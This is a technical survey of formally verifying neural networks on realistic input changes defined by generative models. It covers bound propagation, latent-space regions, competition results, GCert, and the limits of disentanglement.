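# Verifying neural networks over realistic input changes defined by generative models

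## What a certificate says, and what changes when the inputs are generated

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a neural network behaves correctly on every input in a specified set. Unlike testing, which counts errors on a finite number of inputs, verification can cover an infinite set. For image networks, the set is most often a norm ball, which contains all images whose pixels differ from those of a given image by at most a fixed amount. Norm balls suit the study of adversarial attacks, in which someone alters pixels by amounts too small to see. Changes in lighting, pose or weather are different because they alter many pixels together and by large amounts. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues point out in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) that no simple formula describes a street sign under varying amounts of snow. Researchers have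 therefore begun to define the set with a generative model, a program that produces images, and to prove that the network being verified is correct on every image the model produces as its settings vary over a range.

### What a verifier takes in and returns

A verifier takes in a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, usually with a time limit. Suppose the network is a classifier, which computes a score for each possible class and picks the highest. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the output condition as a margin:

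m(x) = (score of the correct class) − (highest score of any other class)

The verifier then has to decide whether m(x) > 0 for every x in the input set. It can report that the property holds, report that it fails and provide a counterexample (an input in the set for which m(x) ≤ 0), or stop without an answer. The annual competition for these tools awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for running out of time, and it deducts 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

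A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Some authors use the word more narrowly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) criticizes the inconsistent use of "robustness", "certification" and "verification" across communities, and reserves "certification" for methods that directly return a radius within which the classifier's answer cannot change.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. A tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 contest, can report a false property as proved. It samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and reports a proof if the extremes it finds satisfy the condition, but an input that violates the condition may lie between the samples. Ladner and colleagues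 penalised two of its answers on a benchmark of 21 problems about generated images.

Most verification research concerns ReLU networks, whose neurons pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative values with zero. *Lipschitz Thinking* recounts a proof that complete verification of these networks is NP-complete. In the worst case, the running time of every known complete method therefore grows very rapidly with the size of the network.

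### Two pixels and a change of brightness

A two-pixel example shows why the choice of input set matters. The image has pixel values (0.1, 0.5), and the classifier labels it correctly whenever the second pixel is brighter than the first. The margin is the second value minus the first, which here is 0.4.

Now the light increases, adding the same amount t to both pixels, where t can be anything from 0 to 0.4. The images run from (0.1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.9). The margin is (0.5 + t) − (0.1 + t) = 0.4 for every t, which proves the property for the whole range of brightness.

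The result is different for a norm ball centred on the original image. Brightening changes a pixel by at most 0.4, so the smallest such ball that contains all the brightened images has radius 0.4 in the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two images by their largest pixel difference. That ball also contains (0.5, 0.1), where the first pixel has risen by 0.4 and the second has fallen by 0.4. The classifier gets this image wrong, so the property is false on the ball and no verifier can prove it. In a ball of radius r, the first pixel can rise to 0.1 + r while the second falls to 0.5 − r, so the second is always brighter only if r is below 0.2. The largest ball a verifier can certify therefore has a radius just under 0.2 and covers less than half of the brightness range.

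The smaller ball does cover images that the brightness range leaves out, such as those with independent noise on each pixel. Neither set contains the other, and which one a user needs depends on what will happen to the camera.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

The algebra is easy for two pixels, but for a network with millions of parameters, verifiers use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each layer's values from the bounds on the layer before, until it reaches the margin. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the property holds.

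The simplest bounds are intervals. In the example, the first pixel lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the second between 0.5 and 0.9, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This bound is sound, since the true margin is 0.4, but it is too loose to prove that the margin is positive. Separate intervals don't capture the fact that both pixels depend on the same t, so they also include the image (0.5, 0.5), which no change of brightness produces. Linear bounds avoid this problem by keeping each value as an expression in t, so the t terms cancel in the margin.

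This algebra fails when a ReLU neuron's input can be either positive or negative, because the output then doesn't follow a single straight line. Verifiers usually handle this by enclosing the neuron between two lines, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes. If the input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 that the verifier can tune. For an input between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which allows an output of 0.75 at z = 0, where the neuron outputs 0. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a true property can end up with a negative lower bound, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) treats as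 a false alarm.

Branch and bound removes false alarms by splitting the problem into smaller cases. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how the verifier either divides the input set or fixes one undecided neuron as on or off, then computes new bounds for each case. The verifier certifies the property once every case passes and refutes it as soon as one case yields a real counterexample. In the brightness example, one split is enough, even with plain intervals. For t from 0 to 0.2 the margin is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and for t from 0.2 to 0.4 it is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

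According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 contest were again those that run linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These results do not really support the conclusion *Lipschitz Thinking* draws from the NP-completeness result, that verification research now concentrates on incomplete methods. Verification is still NP-complete in the worst case, but many problems of practical interest avoid that case.

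### Generators, encoders and latent space

Generative models can represent changes such as snow that, unlike a change in brightness, have no formula. A generator is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a latent vector, typically a short list of numbers, into an image. The latent space is the space of all such vectors, and an encoder is a network that turns an image into a latent vector. One of the contest's benchmarks has a generator that draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. It takes five numbers, one for the distance to that vehicle and four for the rest of the scene, and returns an image of up to 64 by 64 pixels.

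Four families of generative model recur in the literature:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones while the generator learns to defeat it.
- A variational autoencoder trains an encoder and a generator together, so that encoding an image and generating from the result gives back something close to the original, and so that the latent vectors follow a simple known distribution.
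- A normalizing flow builds its generator entirely from invertible steps, which makes the encoder exact but requires a latent vector with as many entries as the image has values.
- A diffusion model starts from random noise and applies a denoising network many times over until an image remains.

Many of these models also accept a condition, such as the distance in the driving benchmark or a photograph for the generator to alter.

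The two-pixel example already contains a generator, G(z) = (0.1 + z, 0.5 + z). Its latent space is a line, and the latent region, the set of latent vectors the proof should cover, is the segment from 0 to 0.4.

### The composed problem

Write f for the network under test, G for the generator and Z for the latent region. The problem is then to prove that

f(G(z)) is correct for every z in Z.

A verifier can treat the generator followed by the network under test as one composed network, with the latent vector as its input. Wu and colleagues do this for classifiers. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder that takes an original image and a latent vector, and Z is a ball of latent vectors around a centre that another network computes for that image. A property holds for every image in the generated set exactly when it holds for the composed network at every z in Z, so the tools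 built for norm balls apply in principle. This was difficult in practice in 2022 because image generators mostly end in S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, which verifiers of the time could bound only loosely.

Several composed networks are now standard benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues' 2026 results indicate what is feasible. One benchmark, based on the work of Wu and colleagues, joins a generator that shears handwritten digits to a digit classifier. Six tools settled all 72 of its problems, proving 64 and refuting 8. Another joins an image generator to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, and nine tools settled all 60 of its problems. The driving benchmark is harder, with networks of 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some of them vision transformers. The two best tools proved 8 of its 21 properties, refuted 12 and left one open. In this benchmark, the network attached to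 the generator is the generator's own discriminator, which also estimates the distance to the vehicle. The property is that this estimate agrees with the distance requested. A proof therefore shows only that the two halves of one GAN are consistent, and does not certify a perception system that would be used in a car.

When verification fails, the counterexample is a latent vector, and a person can look at the image it generates. Wu and colleagues list this as a practical advantage of the method. A plausible image that the classifier gets wrong indicates a fault in the classifier, while a garbled image indicates that the generator needs more training data in that region.

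### Four premises between the proof and the camera

A successful proof about f(G(z)) concerns generated images only. Before it says anything about real ones, four premises have to be true:

1. The proof holds, so that f(G(z)) really is correct for every z in Z.
2. Every real image under the stated conditions lies within some distance r of a generated one.
3. The proof has enough slack to tolerate r, meaning that the network's answer stays the same on every image within r of a generated image.
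4. The specified label is right for every generated image.

Any real image under the stated conditions has a generated image within r of it. The network gives the specified label to that generated image and, because of the slack, to the real image as well. The network is correct on the real image because the specified label is the true one, provided that the real image and its generated neighbour show the same thing. This is a safe assumption only while r is small.

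In the two-pixel case, moving each pixel by at most r changes the margin by at most 2r, so a margin of 0.4 leaves enough slack for any r below 0.2. If sensor noise shifts each pixel by up to 0.05, the margin is still at least 0.3. But suppose a lamp lights only the first pixel and gives the image (0.55, 0.5). The nearest generated image is 0.225 away, which exceeds the slack, and the classifier gets the real image wrong. The certificate is still valid because it covers only the generator's images, and the generator did not model the lamp.

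A claimed proof may itself be wrong, since verifiers are software and can have bugs. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a proof normally has to be taken on trust. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, chosen so that the usual attacks would miss them, and found bugs in three leading tools: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. They also note that Marabou's team reported 100% success on one benchmark in the 2023 contest, but the result was unsound because of a problem with an external solver. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues penalised at least one answer from eight of the thirteen tools, although some of these answers were faulty counterexamples, not false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, received no penalties. The organisers eventually aim to require proofs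 that a separate program can check.

The network a verifier analyses also differs from the one that runs, because verifiers assume exact real arithmetic and computers round. In double precision, rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this to build networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier tested. In a network that hasn't been deliberately sabotaged, rounding should matter mainly where the margin is close to zero, which is another reason to want a larger margin.

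Slack is a mathematical property of the two networks, so a verifier can help establish it, but coverage, the degree to which real images lie in or near the generated set, is an empirical matter. For coverage, Wu and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem about conditional variational autoencoders: if the training loss is low enough over the whole population of images, then with high probability a real altered image lies within a small distance of one generated from a short latent vector. This is weaker than the second premise, which covers every real image, and the loss is an average over a population that nobody observes in full. Wu and colleagues say the obvious limitation of their approach is that it depends on the generator's quality.

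Another difficulty is that the original label may not fit every generated image. A generator that adds snow to a stop sign may bury the sign completely at the far end of its latent region. The specification still requires the classifier to answer "stop" there, although no person could read the sign, so a classifier that abstains will fail.

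## Describing a set of realistic images as a region of latent space

The latent region Z determines what a certificate for a composed network means. The table lists the main shapes used for Z, where e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of two images, z₀ is the encoding of a single image, each v is a direction in latent space, and δ is a radius.

| Region | Latent vectors it contains | Example of a property |
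|---|---|---|
| Segment between two encodings | e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), with α from 0 to 1 | The answer stays the same as a head turns from left to right |
| Interval along one axis | z₀ + t·v, with t from 0 to T | The answer stays the same as rain increases to a set level |
| Box over several axes | z₀ + t₁v₁ + … + tₖvₖ, with each t in its own interval | The answer stays the same for every mixture of rain and darkness |
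| Ball around an encoding | every z with ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ δ | The answer stays the same under all the changes the generator has learned, up to a certain size |
| State range times latent box | (c, z), with c in C and z in a box | The estimated distance is accurate at every position in C, however worn the road markings are |

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) used a line segment between the encodings of a photograph of a head and its mirror image. From points along this segment, the generator produces views of the head at intermediate angles. They checked whether a classifier for an attribute such as baldness gives the same answer along the whole segment. In a probabilistic version, the classifier has to be right on at least a given fraction of the segment, such as 95%. Their verifier computes guaranteed bounds on that fraction, whereas sampling would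 only estimate it.

Defining a segment requires only two images and no knowledge of the latent space, but *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) points out several problems with it. The second image may not exist, since someone with a photograph of a dog lying down may not have one of the same dog standing. Other attributes can change along the segment, so a face that turns may also change gender. The segment can also leave the intended range. For example, a segment between an image and a copy rotated by 30° may include an image rotated by 90°.

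Yuan and colleagues instead use an interval along one axis, which removes the need for a second image. However, the direction v has to change only one attribute, and has to change it continuously with t. Ordinary generators don't have such directions, so Yuan and colleagues retrain theirs to create them.

Many changes need more than one number. Two photographs with equally heavy snow can differ in where the flakes fall, and a single t can't describe that. Separate certificates for rain and for darkness also don't cover rain at night, because each applies only when the other change is zero. A box in latent space covers the combinations if someone has found a meaningful direction for each change.

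A ball can be defined without naming directions in latent space. It limits the total distance from the centre, so a vector that moves far in one direction can move less in the others. In high dimensions, this makes a ball much smaller than the box around it. If each of 100 entries can vary by up to δ either way, the corners of the box are 10δ from the centre, while the ball has radius δ. A drawback is that the ball's definition doesn't show which image changes it includes, since these depend on the data used to train the generator.

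Specifications that use the first four shapes usually set a single correct answer for the whole region. When a network estimates a distance, the correct answer has to vary with the input, and the state c in the last row provides that answer.

### Learning the set from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, showed how to learn a ball of this kind from data, and Wu and colleagues later verified classifiers on it. For an image x, the learned set is

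S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Here the generator G alters the image x, and a second network computes μ(x) and σ(x), each with one entry per latent dimension. The vectors z fill a ball around zero, and zσ(x) is an entry-by-entry product. The generator's latent inputs, μ(x) + zσ(x), therefore fill an ellipsoid centred on μ(x) that is wider along the axes where σ(x) is larger.

The training data are pairs (x, x̃) of a clean image and a changed version of it. One of Wong and Kolter's data sets pairs each of 50,000 small photographs with 12 damaged copies, with fog, frost, snow, several kinds of blur and other effects. Another contains a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. None of these conditions counts as the clean one, so Wong and Kolter paired photographs of the same scene at random.

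Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks trained together:

- The prior network receives only x and outputs μ(x) and σ(x), the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over latent vectors.
- The encoder receives both x and x̃ and outputs the mean μ(x, x̃) and standard deviation σ(x, x̃) of another normal distribution, which should favour latent vectors that produce this particular change.
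- The generator receives x and a latent vector w drawn from the encoder's distribution, and tries to reproduce x̃.

Apart from a constant, the quantity that training minimises is

½‖x̃ − G(x, w)‖² + KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior's distribution)

averaged over the draws of w and over the training pairs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Between two normal distributions of this kind it is a sum over the latent dimensions, and dimension i contributes, among other terms,

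½ ((μᵢ(x, x̃) − μᵢ(x)) / σᵢ(x))²

The sum of this over the dimensions is half the squared length of the vector z that represents the change from x to x̃. Training therefore pulls the vectors for real changes towards the centre of the ball. The reconstruction term keeps them apart, because the generator can't produce both fog and snow from the same vector. Wong and Kolter adjusted this balance by giving the KL term a weight of 0.01 for the damaged photographs and 1 for lighting.

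The encoder doesn't appear in the definition of S(x), but it helps to choose δ. Wong and Kolter's theorems relate the size of ball required to the training loss, but in practice they computed

δ = the largest ‖(μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖ over a set of held-out pairs

This gives the smallest ball that contains the mean encoding of every held-out change. They accept that the ball may also include unintended changes because, when defending against attacks, they prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small. An oversized set is more of a problem for verification, since a single misclassified image anywhere in the ball makes the property false.

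### The radius has no fixed meaning

Wong and Kolter's rule gave a radius of δ = 14 for rotated, scaled and shifted digits, 28 for the damaged photographs and 17 for lighting. When they retrained the lighting model at two higher resolutions, δ became 25 and then 21. As Wu and colleagues note, σ(x) rescales the ball for each image and each model, so the same δ allows different amounts of change.

Even within one model, the radius determines which kinds of change the set includes. In the damaged-photograph model, each kind of damage lies in its own range of distances from the centre. A ball of radius 5 includes defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but excludes fog, frost and snow. A certificate for that ball would cover none of the weather effects in the training data, even though the model learned to generate them.

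Wong and Kolter report results at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain 25%, 50% and 75% of the encodings. Their best classifier kept 72.1% accuracy under attack at the smallest of these radii and 55.6% at the largest.

Probability is another way to interpret a radius, but it depends heavily on dimension. Suppose the latent vector follows a standard normal distribution. The probability that it lies within a distance of 2 from the centre is

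- in 2 dimensions, 1 − e⁻² ≈ 86%
- in 10 dimensions, 1 − 7e⁻² ≈ 5%

The squared length of such a vector averages k in k dimensions, so a typical vector in 10 dimensions has a length of about 3.2 and lies well outside the ball. The ball's radius would have to nearly double to contain 86% of the probability in 10 dimensions.

The two ways of measuring can give very different results. In the damaged-photograph model, the latent vectors have about 500 entries, so a random draw has a typical length of about 22. A ball of radius 3.9 contains half of the encoded real changes but almost none of the model's random samples. This is probably because a mean encoding stays close to the centre in every dimension that the model hardly uses, while a random draw varies in all of them. A claim that a certificate covers "half of the changes" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it means encoded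 real changes or random samples.

In *VeriFlow* (2026), Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner instead let the user choose a probability q. Their method returns the latent region that produces the most likely images, up to a total probability of q. This requires a normalizing flow that stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, so that more likely latent vectors always produce more likely images. Variational autoencoders and GANs don't guarantee this, and a variational autoencoder can place a common image far from the centre of its latent space. They also measure the length of latent vectors in a norm whose balls have flat sides, which lets a verifier describe the region exactly with linear constraints. The probability is still calculated from the learned distribution, so they recommend adjusting the region's radius until it contains a share q of a separate test set.

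### Local and global specifications

The set S(x) depends on one image x, which makes the specification local. Each test image requires its own proof, and these proofs need not cover a new image. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, criticise local specifications for this reason, since a network in use is very likely to encounter inputs unlike any known one. A global specification has no starting image. If the generator produces whole images instead of altering a given one, the latent region can represent a whole class of images.

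Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defined two global properties of this kind. They assume a separate generator G_c for each class c and draw the latent vector z from a standard normal distribution. With η as the permitted failure rate, a classifier f is globally correct if, for every class,

P( f(G_c(z)) = c ) ≥ 1 − η

and globally robust if

P( f(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ within δ of z ) ≥ 1 − η

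The failure rate is necessary because generators make some bad images. When five people looked at 100 generated digits, 4 of the images were unrecognisable or misidentified.

Global correctness can be estimated by sampling alone, to within about one percentage point with 10,000 samples. Fijalkow and Gupta found differences that the standard test set did not show. Their smallest classifier scored 99.79% on the test set, 98.89% on images from a GAN trained on the same kind of digits, and 92.82% on images from a GAN also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. The score therefore depends strongly on what the generator learned. Two GANs trained in the same way on separate halves of a larger data set gave nearly the same results, so the choice of particular generator matters much less.

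Global robustness takes much longer to check because every sample needs its own local proof. With 2019 tools, each proof took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes. At one minute each, 10,000 proofs take about a week. Fijalkow and Gupta instead searched for counterexamples, which took less than a minute. Even a full run would only have estimated statistically how often the local property holds, without proving it for the whole latent space.

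Abu Zaid and colleagues replace the sampling with a single proof. They require that, for every latent vector in the region of probability q, the classifier gives the same answer on the generated image and on every image within a small pixel distance of it. For handwritten zeros and a small classifier, the proof took 3.7 seconds, about as long as 170 separate local proofs with the same tool. However, it covered only a small box containing less than 1% of the intended region, because the verifier behaved erratically when they combined several networks. The timing is therefore optimistic, and it does not show whether a proof for the full region is feasible.

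### Proving a distance estimate correct over a range of positions

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, did complete a global analysis, on a very small problem. Their network estimates a car's distance from a lane marker, using images from a front camera. The generator takes the distance d and the car's yaw angle θ and draws what the camera would see. They trained it on 10,000 images from a driving simulator, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels in black and white. Since d is an input to the generator, the specification can refer to the true distance:

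|f(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 m for every (d, θ) in the region

They let d run from −3 to −0.37 metres, where negative values mean left of the marker, and θ from −0.03 to 0.17 radians. They divided this region into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.01 radians, and ran a solver on every cell. It proved the property in 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no conclusion in 126. The run took 208.43 hours, with up to five cells processed at once.

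Each counterexample here is a distance and an angle, so a program can use it without anyone looking at the image. The failures occurred close to the marker at negative angles and about 3 metres away at positive ones.

The second experiment added a gap of varying width in the painted line. Gap width wasn't part of the state, so Serrano and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder to represent it with one latent number z. The region was the product of a state range C and an interval for z from −0.1 to 0.1. They divided this region into 242 cells. With a tolerance of 0.5, the solver proved the property for 89 cells, refuted it for 88 and left 65 undecided.

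This tolerance is very loose. The distances in C run only from −1 to −0.75, so if the tolerance is in the same units, a network that output −0.875 for every image would satisfy the property in every cell. The 218 proofs in the first experiment are more informative because the distances there span more than ten times the tolerance, which rules out a constant output.

### Specifications that contain other networks

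In all of these specifications a neural network, the generator, defines which images matter. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, generalise this by allowing any trained network to appear in a logical formula. Their example is a car that has to slow down at stop signs. Nobody can describe every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, so they propose training a separate detector g and requiring, for every image x, that

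if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

The network g is called a specification network. The verifier translates both networks into constraints and searches for an image on which the detector outputs "yes" but the controller does not slow down.

An autoencoder A, which is an encoder followed by a generator, can also be a specification network. It usually reproduces familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the condition ‖x − A(x)‖ ≤ ε limits a property to images that resemble the training data. An image passes if it is within ε of its reconstruction, so the property can cover real images that the autoencoder does not reproduce exactly. However, the verifier has to search the full pixel space, whereas a generator usually lets it search a latent space with far fewer dimensions. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM-Based Specifications*,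 attach an invertible encoder to the network under test to verify it against changes in pose, viewpoint and occlusion.

Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on digits and traffic signs, using networks with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons. For traffic signs, they proved that every classifier gave the right class whenever the detector for that class fired. Every other task produced a counterexample, except one that timed out. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties, and they suspect the proofs succeeded because the traffic-sign images were only 16 by 16 pixels.

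A proof of this kind shows that two networks agree, so a stop sign that both miss doesn't count as a violation. Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to make shared mistakes less likely. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference detectors. The detector's accuracy would still need separate testing, because if it never output "yes", every controller would satisfy the specification.

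## Giving a latent direction one meaning

A claim that a network is robust to fog requires a latent direction along which the fog thickens and nothing else changes. Suppose moving along a direction makes a road scene both foggier and darker. If a verifier finds a counterexample, the darkness may have caused it. If it finds a proof, the proof covers each level of fog at only one level of darkness, and not the same fog in brighter light. The network's correct output may also change along the direction, for example if the road bends slightly as the fog thickens.

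Researchers can look for a suitable direction in a trained generator, train an axis with labels, or build the latent space around physical quantities.

### Searching a trained generator

GCert, the framework of Yuan and colleagues, first retrains a generator so that its images change gradually with the latent vector, and then looks for directions in the retrained generator. The search starts from the Jacobian J(z), the matrix of partial derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent entry. For a small step Δz,

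G(z + Δz) − G(z) ≈ J(z)Δz

The squared size of the change in the image is therefore about ΔzᵀJᵀJΔz, so the matrix JᵀJ determines how strongly each latent direction affects the image. The search has three steps:

1. Split JᵀJ into a low-rank matrix R and a noise matrix. This removes the many latent directions that barely affect the image.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of R, which gives perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, in order of their effect on the image.
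3. Keep the first r vectors, where r is the rank of R. Each is a candidate direction, and the images along it are G(z + t·v).

r was about 35 for a generator of detailed face photographs and between 2 and 4 for one trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide. To change one part of a face, such as the eyes, Yuan and colleagues run the search separately on the pixels inside and outside that part. They then project each direction for the eyes onto the directions that leave the rest of the face unchanged.

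The retraining, which comes before the search, makes the changes continuous. In each round, it draws two latent vectors z₀ and z₁ and a point z_λ a fraction λ of the way between them, and adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

‖G(z_λ) − (1 − λ)G(z₀) − λG(z₁)‖

The published formula for this penalty has one sign reversed, evidently by mistake. The penalty favours cross-fading between images. For example, halfway between a digit and a copy rotated by 30°, it is smallest for the two images overlaid, rather than for the digit rotated by 15°. The original training loss has to pull the generator back towards plausible digits.

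A latent direction seems to have one meaning when it represents a simple geometric change. Yuan and colleagues drew a rectangle around the object in each image and measured its position, angle and size. In 10,000 checks, an image generated between two others never differed from either by more than those two differed from each other. The measurements also showed that shifting an object did not rotate or resize it. For attributes such as hair or eyes, they offer only example images because they consider it infeasible to detect or measure such changes automatically.

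### Perpendicular directions can mix meanings

Yuan and colleagues infer from the perpendicular vectors that the attributes change independently, but this doesn't follow. Take an image with two pixels, a road surface of brightness 0.25 and a white marking of brightness 0.75. Suppose the generator already has one input a for fog and another input b for darkness. White fog moves every pixel towards 1, and darkness scales every pixel towards 0, so a pixel of brightness x becomes

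(1 − b)(x + a(1 − x))

In a clear, bright scene, adding fog changes the two pixels at rates of (0.75, 0.25), and adding darkness changes them at rates of (−0.25, −0.75). The matrix JᵀJ then has 0.625 in both diagonal entries and −0.375 in the other two, and its singular vectors are (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2. Moving along (1, 1) adds fog and darkness in equal amounts, which reduces contrast. Moving along (1, −1) adds fog and removes darkness, which brightens the whole image. The generator already had an input that controlled only fog, but the search replaced it with two mixtures of fog and darkness. It would have found fog and darkness separately only if their effects on the pixels had been perpendicular.

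The Jacobian also describes the generator only near one point. At a = 0.5, the direction turns by about 11°, from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.82, 0.57). GCert computes its direction at the original image and follows it in a straight line, so a direction that has one meaning at the start can gain a second meaning further along.

### What GCert's certificates cover

Yuan and colleagues train a separate CycleGAN for each weather effect instead of using the Jacobian. Each CycleGAN learns from two collections of photographs, such as sunny and rainy roads, which need not show the same places. One generator turns sunny images into rainy ones and another does the reverse, and training requires that applying one and then the other return the original image. An extra input sets the strength of the effect, and the continuity penalty applies to that input.

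The effects are considered independent because each has its own generator. This keeps fog separate from rain, but not from whatever else distinguishes the foggy photographs. If headlights or bare trees appear more often in those photographs than in the others, the generator may learn to add them along with the fog.

They tested a steering network on 500 dashboard-camera images. The table gives the share of images for which the verifier proved that the network keeps its steering decision under all changes up to each strength.

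| Effect | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

The verifier was incomplete, so some of the failures may come from loose bounds. The strengths are generator settings, and nobody has converted a strength of 0.8 into metres of visibility.

Complete verification was feasible on handwritten digits, where the average rotation that a classifier tolerated ranged from 41.1° for a network with three fully connected layers to 90.0° for a convolutional network trained on transformed digits. Each proof took less than four seconds. Yuan and colleagues also report that their pixel bounds for rotated digits are about 40% narrower than those of DeepG, an earlier tool (their introduction says 60%). DeepG's bounds enclose every image that the rotation formula produces, whereas GCert's enclose the images that its generator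 produces, so some of the difference could come from rotated images that the generator leaves out.

Yuan and colleagues claim that certification with GCert is sound and complete if the underlying verifier is. This requires the latent segment to contain every image with the intended change and no others. They argue that the segment could miss an image only if two latent vectors produced the same one, which continuity rules out. But a generator can produce a different image for every latent vector and still miss some real ones. The brightness generator from the earlier two-pixel example does this, since it never produces the image in which a lamp lights one pixel.

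Their argument that the segment contains nothing else relies on independence and on a constant C for which

‖z − z′‖ / C ≤ distance between G(z) and G(z′) ≤ C‖z − z′‖

The estimate that C is between 2 and 5 comes from 10,000 sampled inputs and proves nothing about other inputs. The lower bound also conflicts with the search for directions, because a step in a discarded direction barely changes the image, which no moderate C allows. The guarantee therefore holds only relative to the generator.

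### Why unlabelled images are not enough

A representation is disentangled if each latent entry controls one factor of variation, such as fog or darkness. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled images alone. A better search would therefore not be enough by itself to guarantee that a latent direction has one meaning.

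Their theorem concerns a latent vector z with at least two entries that are statistically independent. There are infinitely many invertible maps f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere each entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. If z has two standard normal entries, one such map is a rotation by 45°:

f(z) = ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2)

Suppose z₁ controls fog and z₂ controls darkness. A second generator could take f(z) as its input, undo the rotation and then apply G. It would produce the same images with the same frequencies, but each of its inputs would change both fog and darkness. The images alone therefore cannot determine which generator a method should learn.

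Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. Random seed and tuning mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

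The theorem does not rule out methods that make assumptions about the model and the data. GCert's search in effect assumes that different attributes change the pixels in perpendicular directions, which may be roughly true of smiles and hair colour but is false of fog and darkness. Its weather generators avoid the problem partly because someone has sorted the photographs by weather, which is a form of labelling.

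### Training an axis with labels

Hanspal and Lomuscio reserve some latent entries for named attributes and train them on labelled images, so that 0 means the attribute is absent and 1 means it is fully present. For changes of pose, the values in between must also be meaningful, so they train the pose entries with a procedure for continuous quantities. Both kinds of training require images with known changes. For traffic signs, they transform pictures of signs and blend them into city scenes, and for other objects they render 3D models from known distances and angles.

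One study used an invertible encoder to vary one latent entry at a time and measured the range over which the classifier's answer provably stayed the same. For many images, the proof covered almost the entire range of a labelled axis. Along unlabelled axes, the proofs covered much shorter intervals. When all 32 entries of a small latent space varied together, the largest verified interval was 0.01 either way, and verification succeeded at that size for fewer than 10% of the problems.

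This contrast doesn't show that the classifiers are more robust to the labelled changes. Along some unlabelled axes, the generated object became a different kind of object, so a classifier was right to change its answer. An axis can also pass the test because it has no effect on the image. Hanspal and Lomuscio checked for this by measuring how often a separate detector found the intended change in the generated images. The detector found it less often in larger latent spaces, where they had difficulty getting both good images and distinct attributes.

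They also define a disentanglement ratio. For an image with a known attribute, it is

(highest value on any other labelled axis) / (value on the correct axis)

For continuous changes, the ratio is computed from the variance along each axis over a batch of images instead of the value. A ratio near 0 means the encoder responds on the correct axis alone, and a ratio near 1 means it responds about equally on another axis. Training with labels gave low ratios, while ordinary training gave ratios closer to 1.

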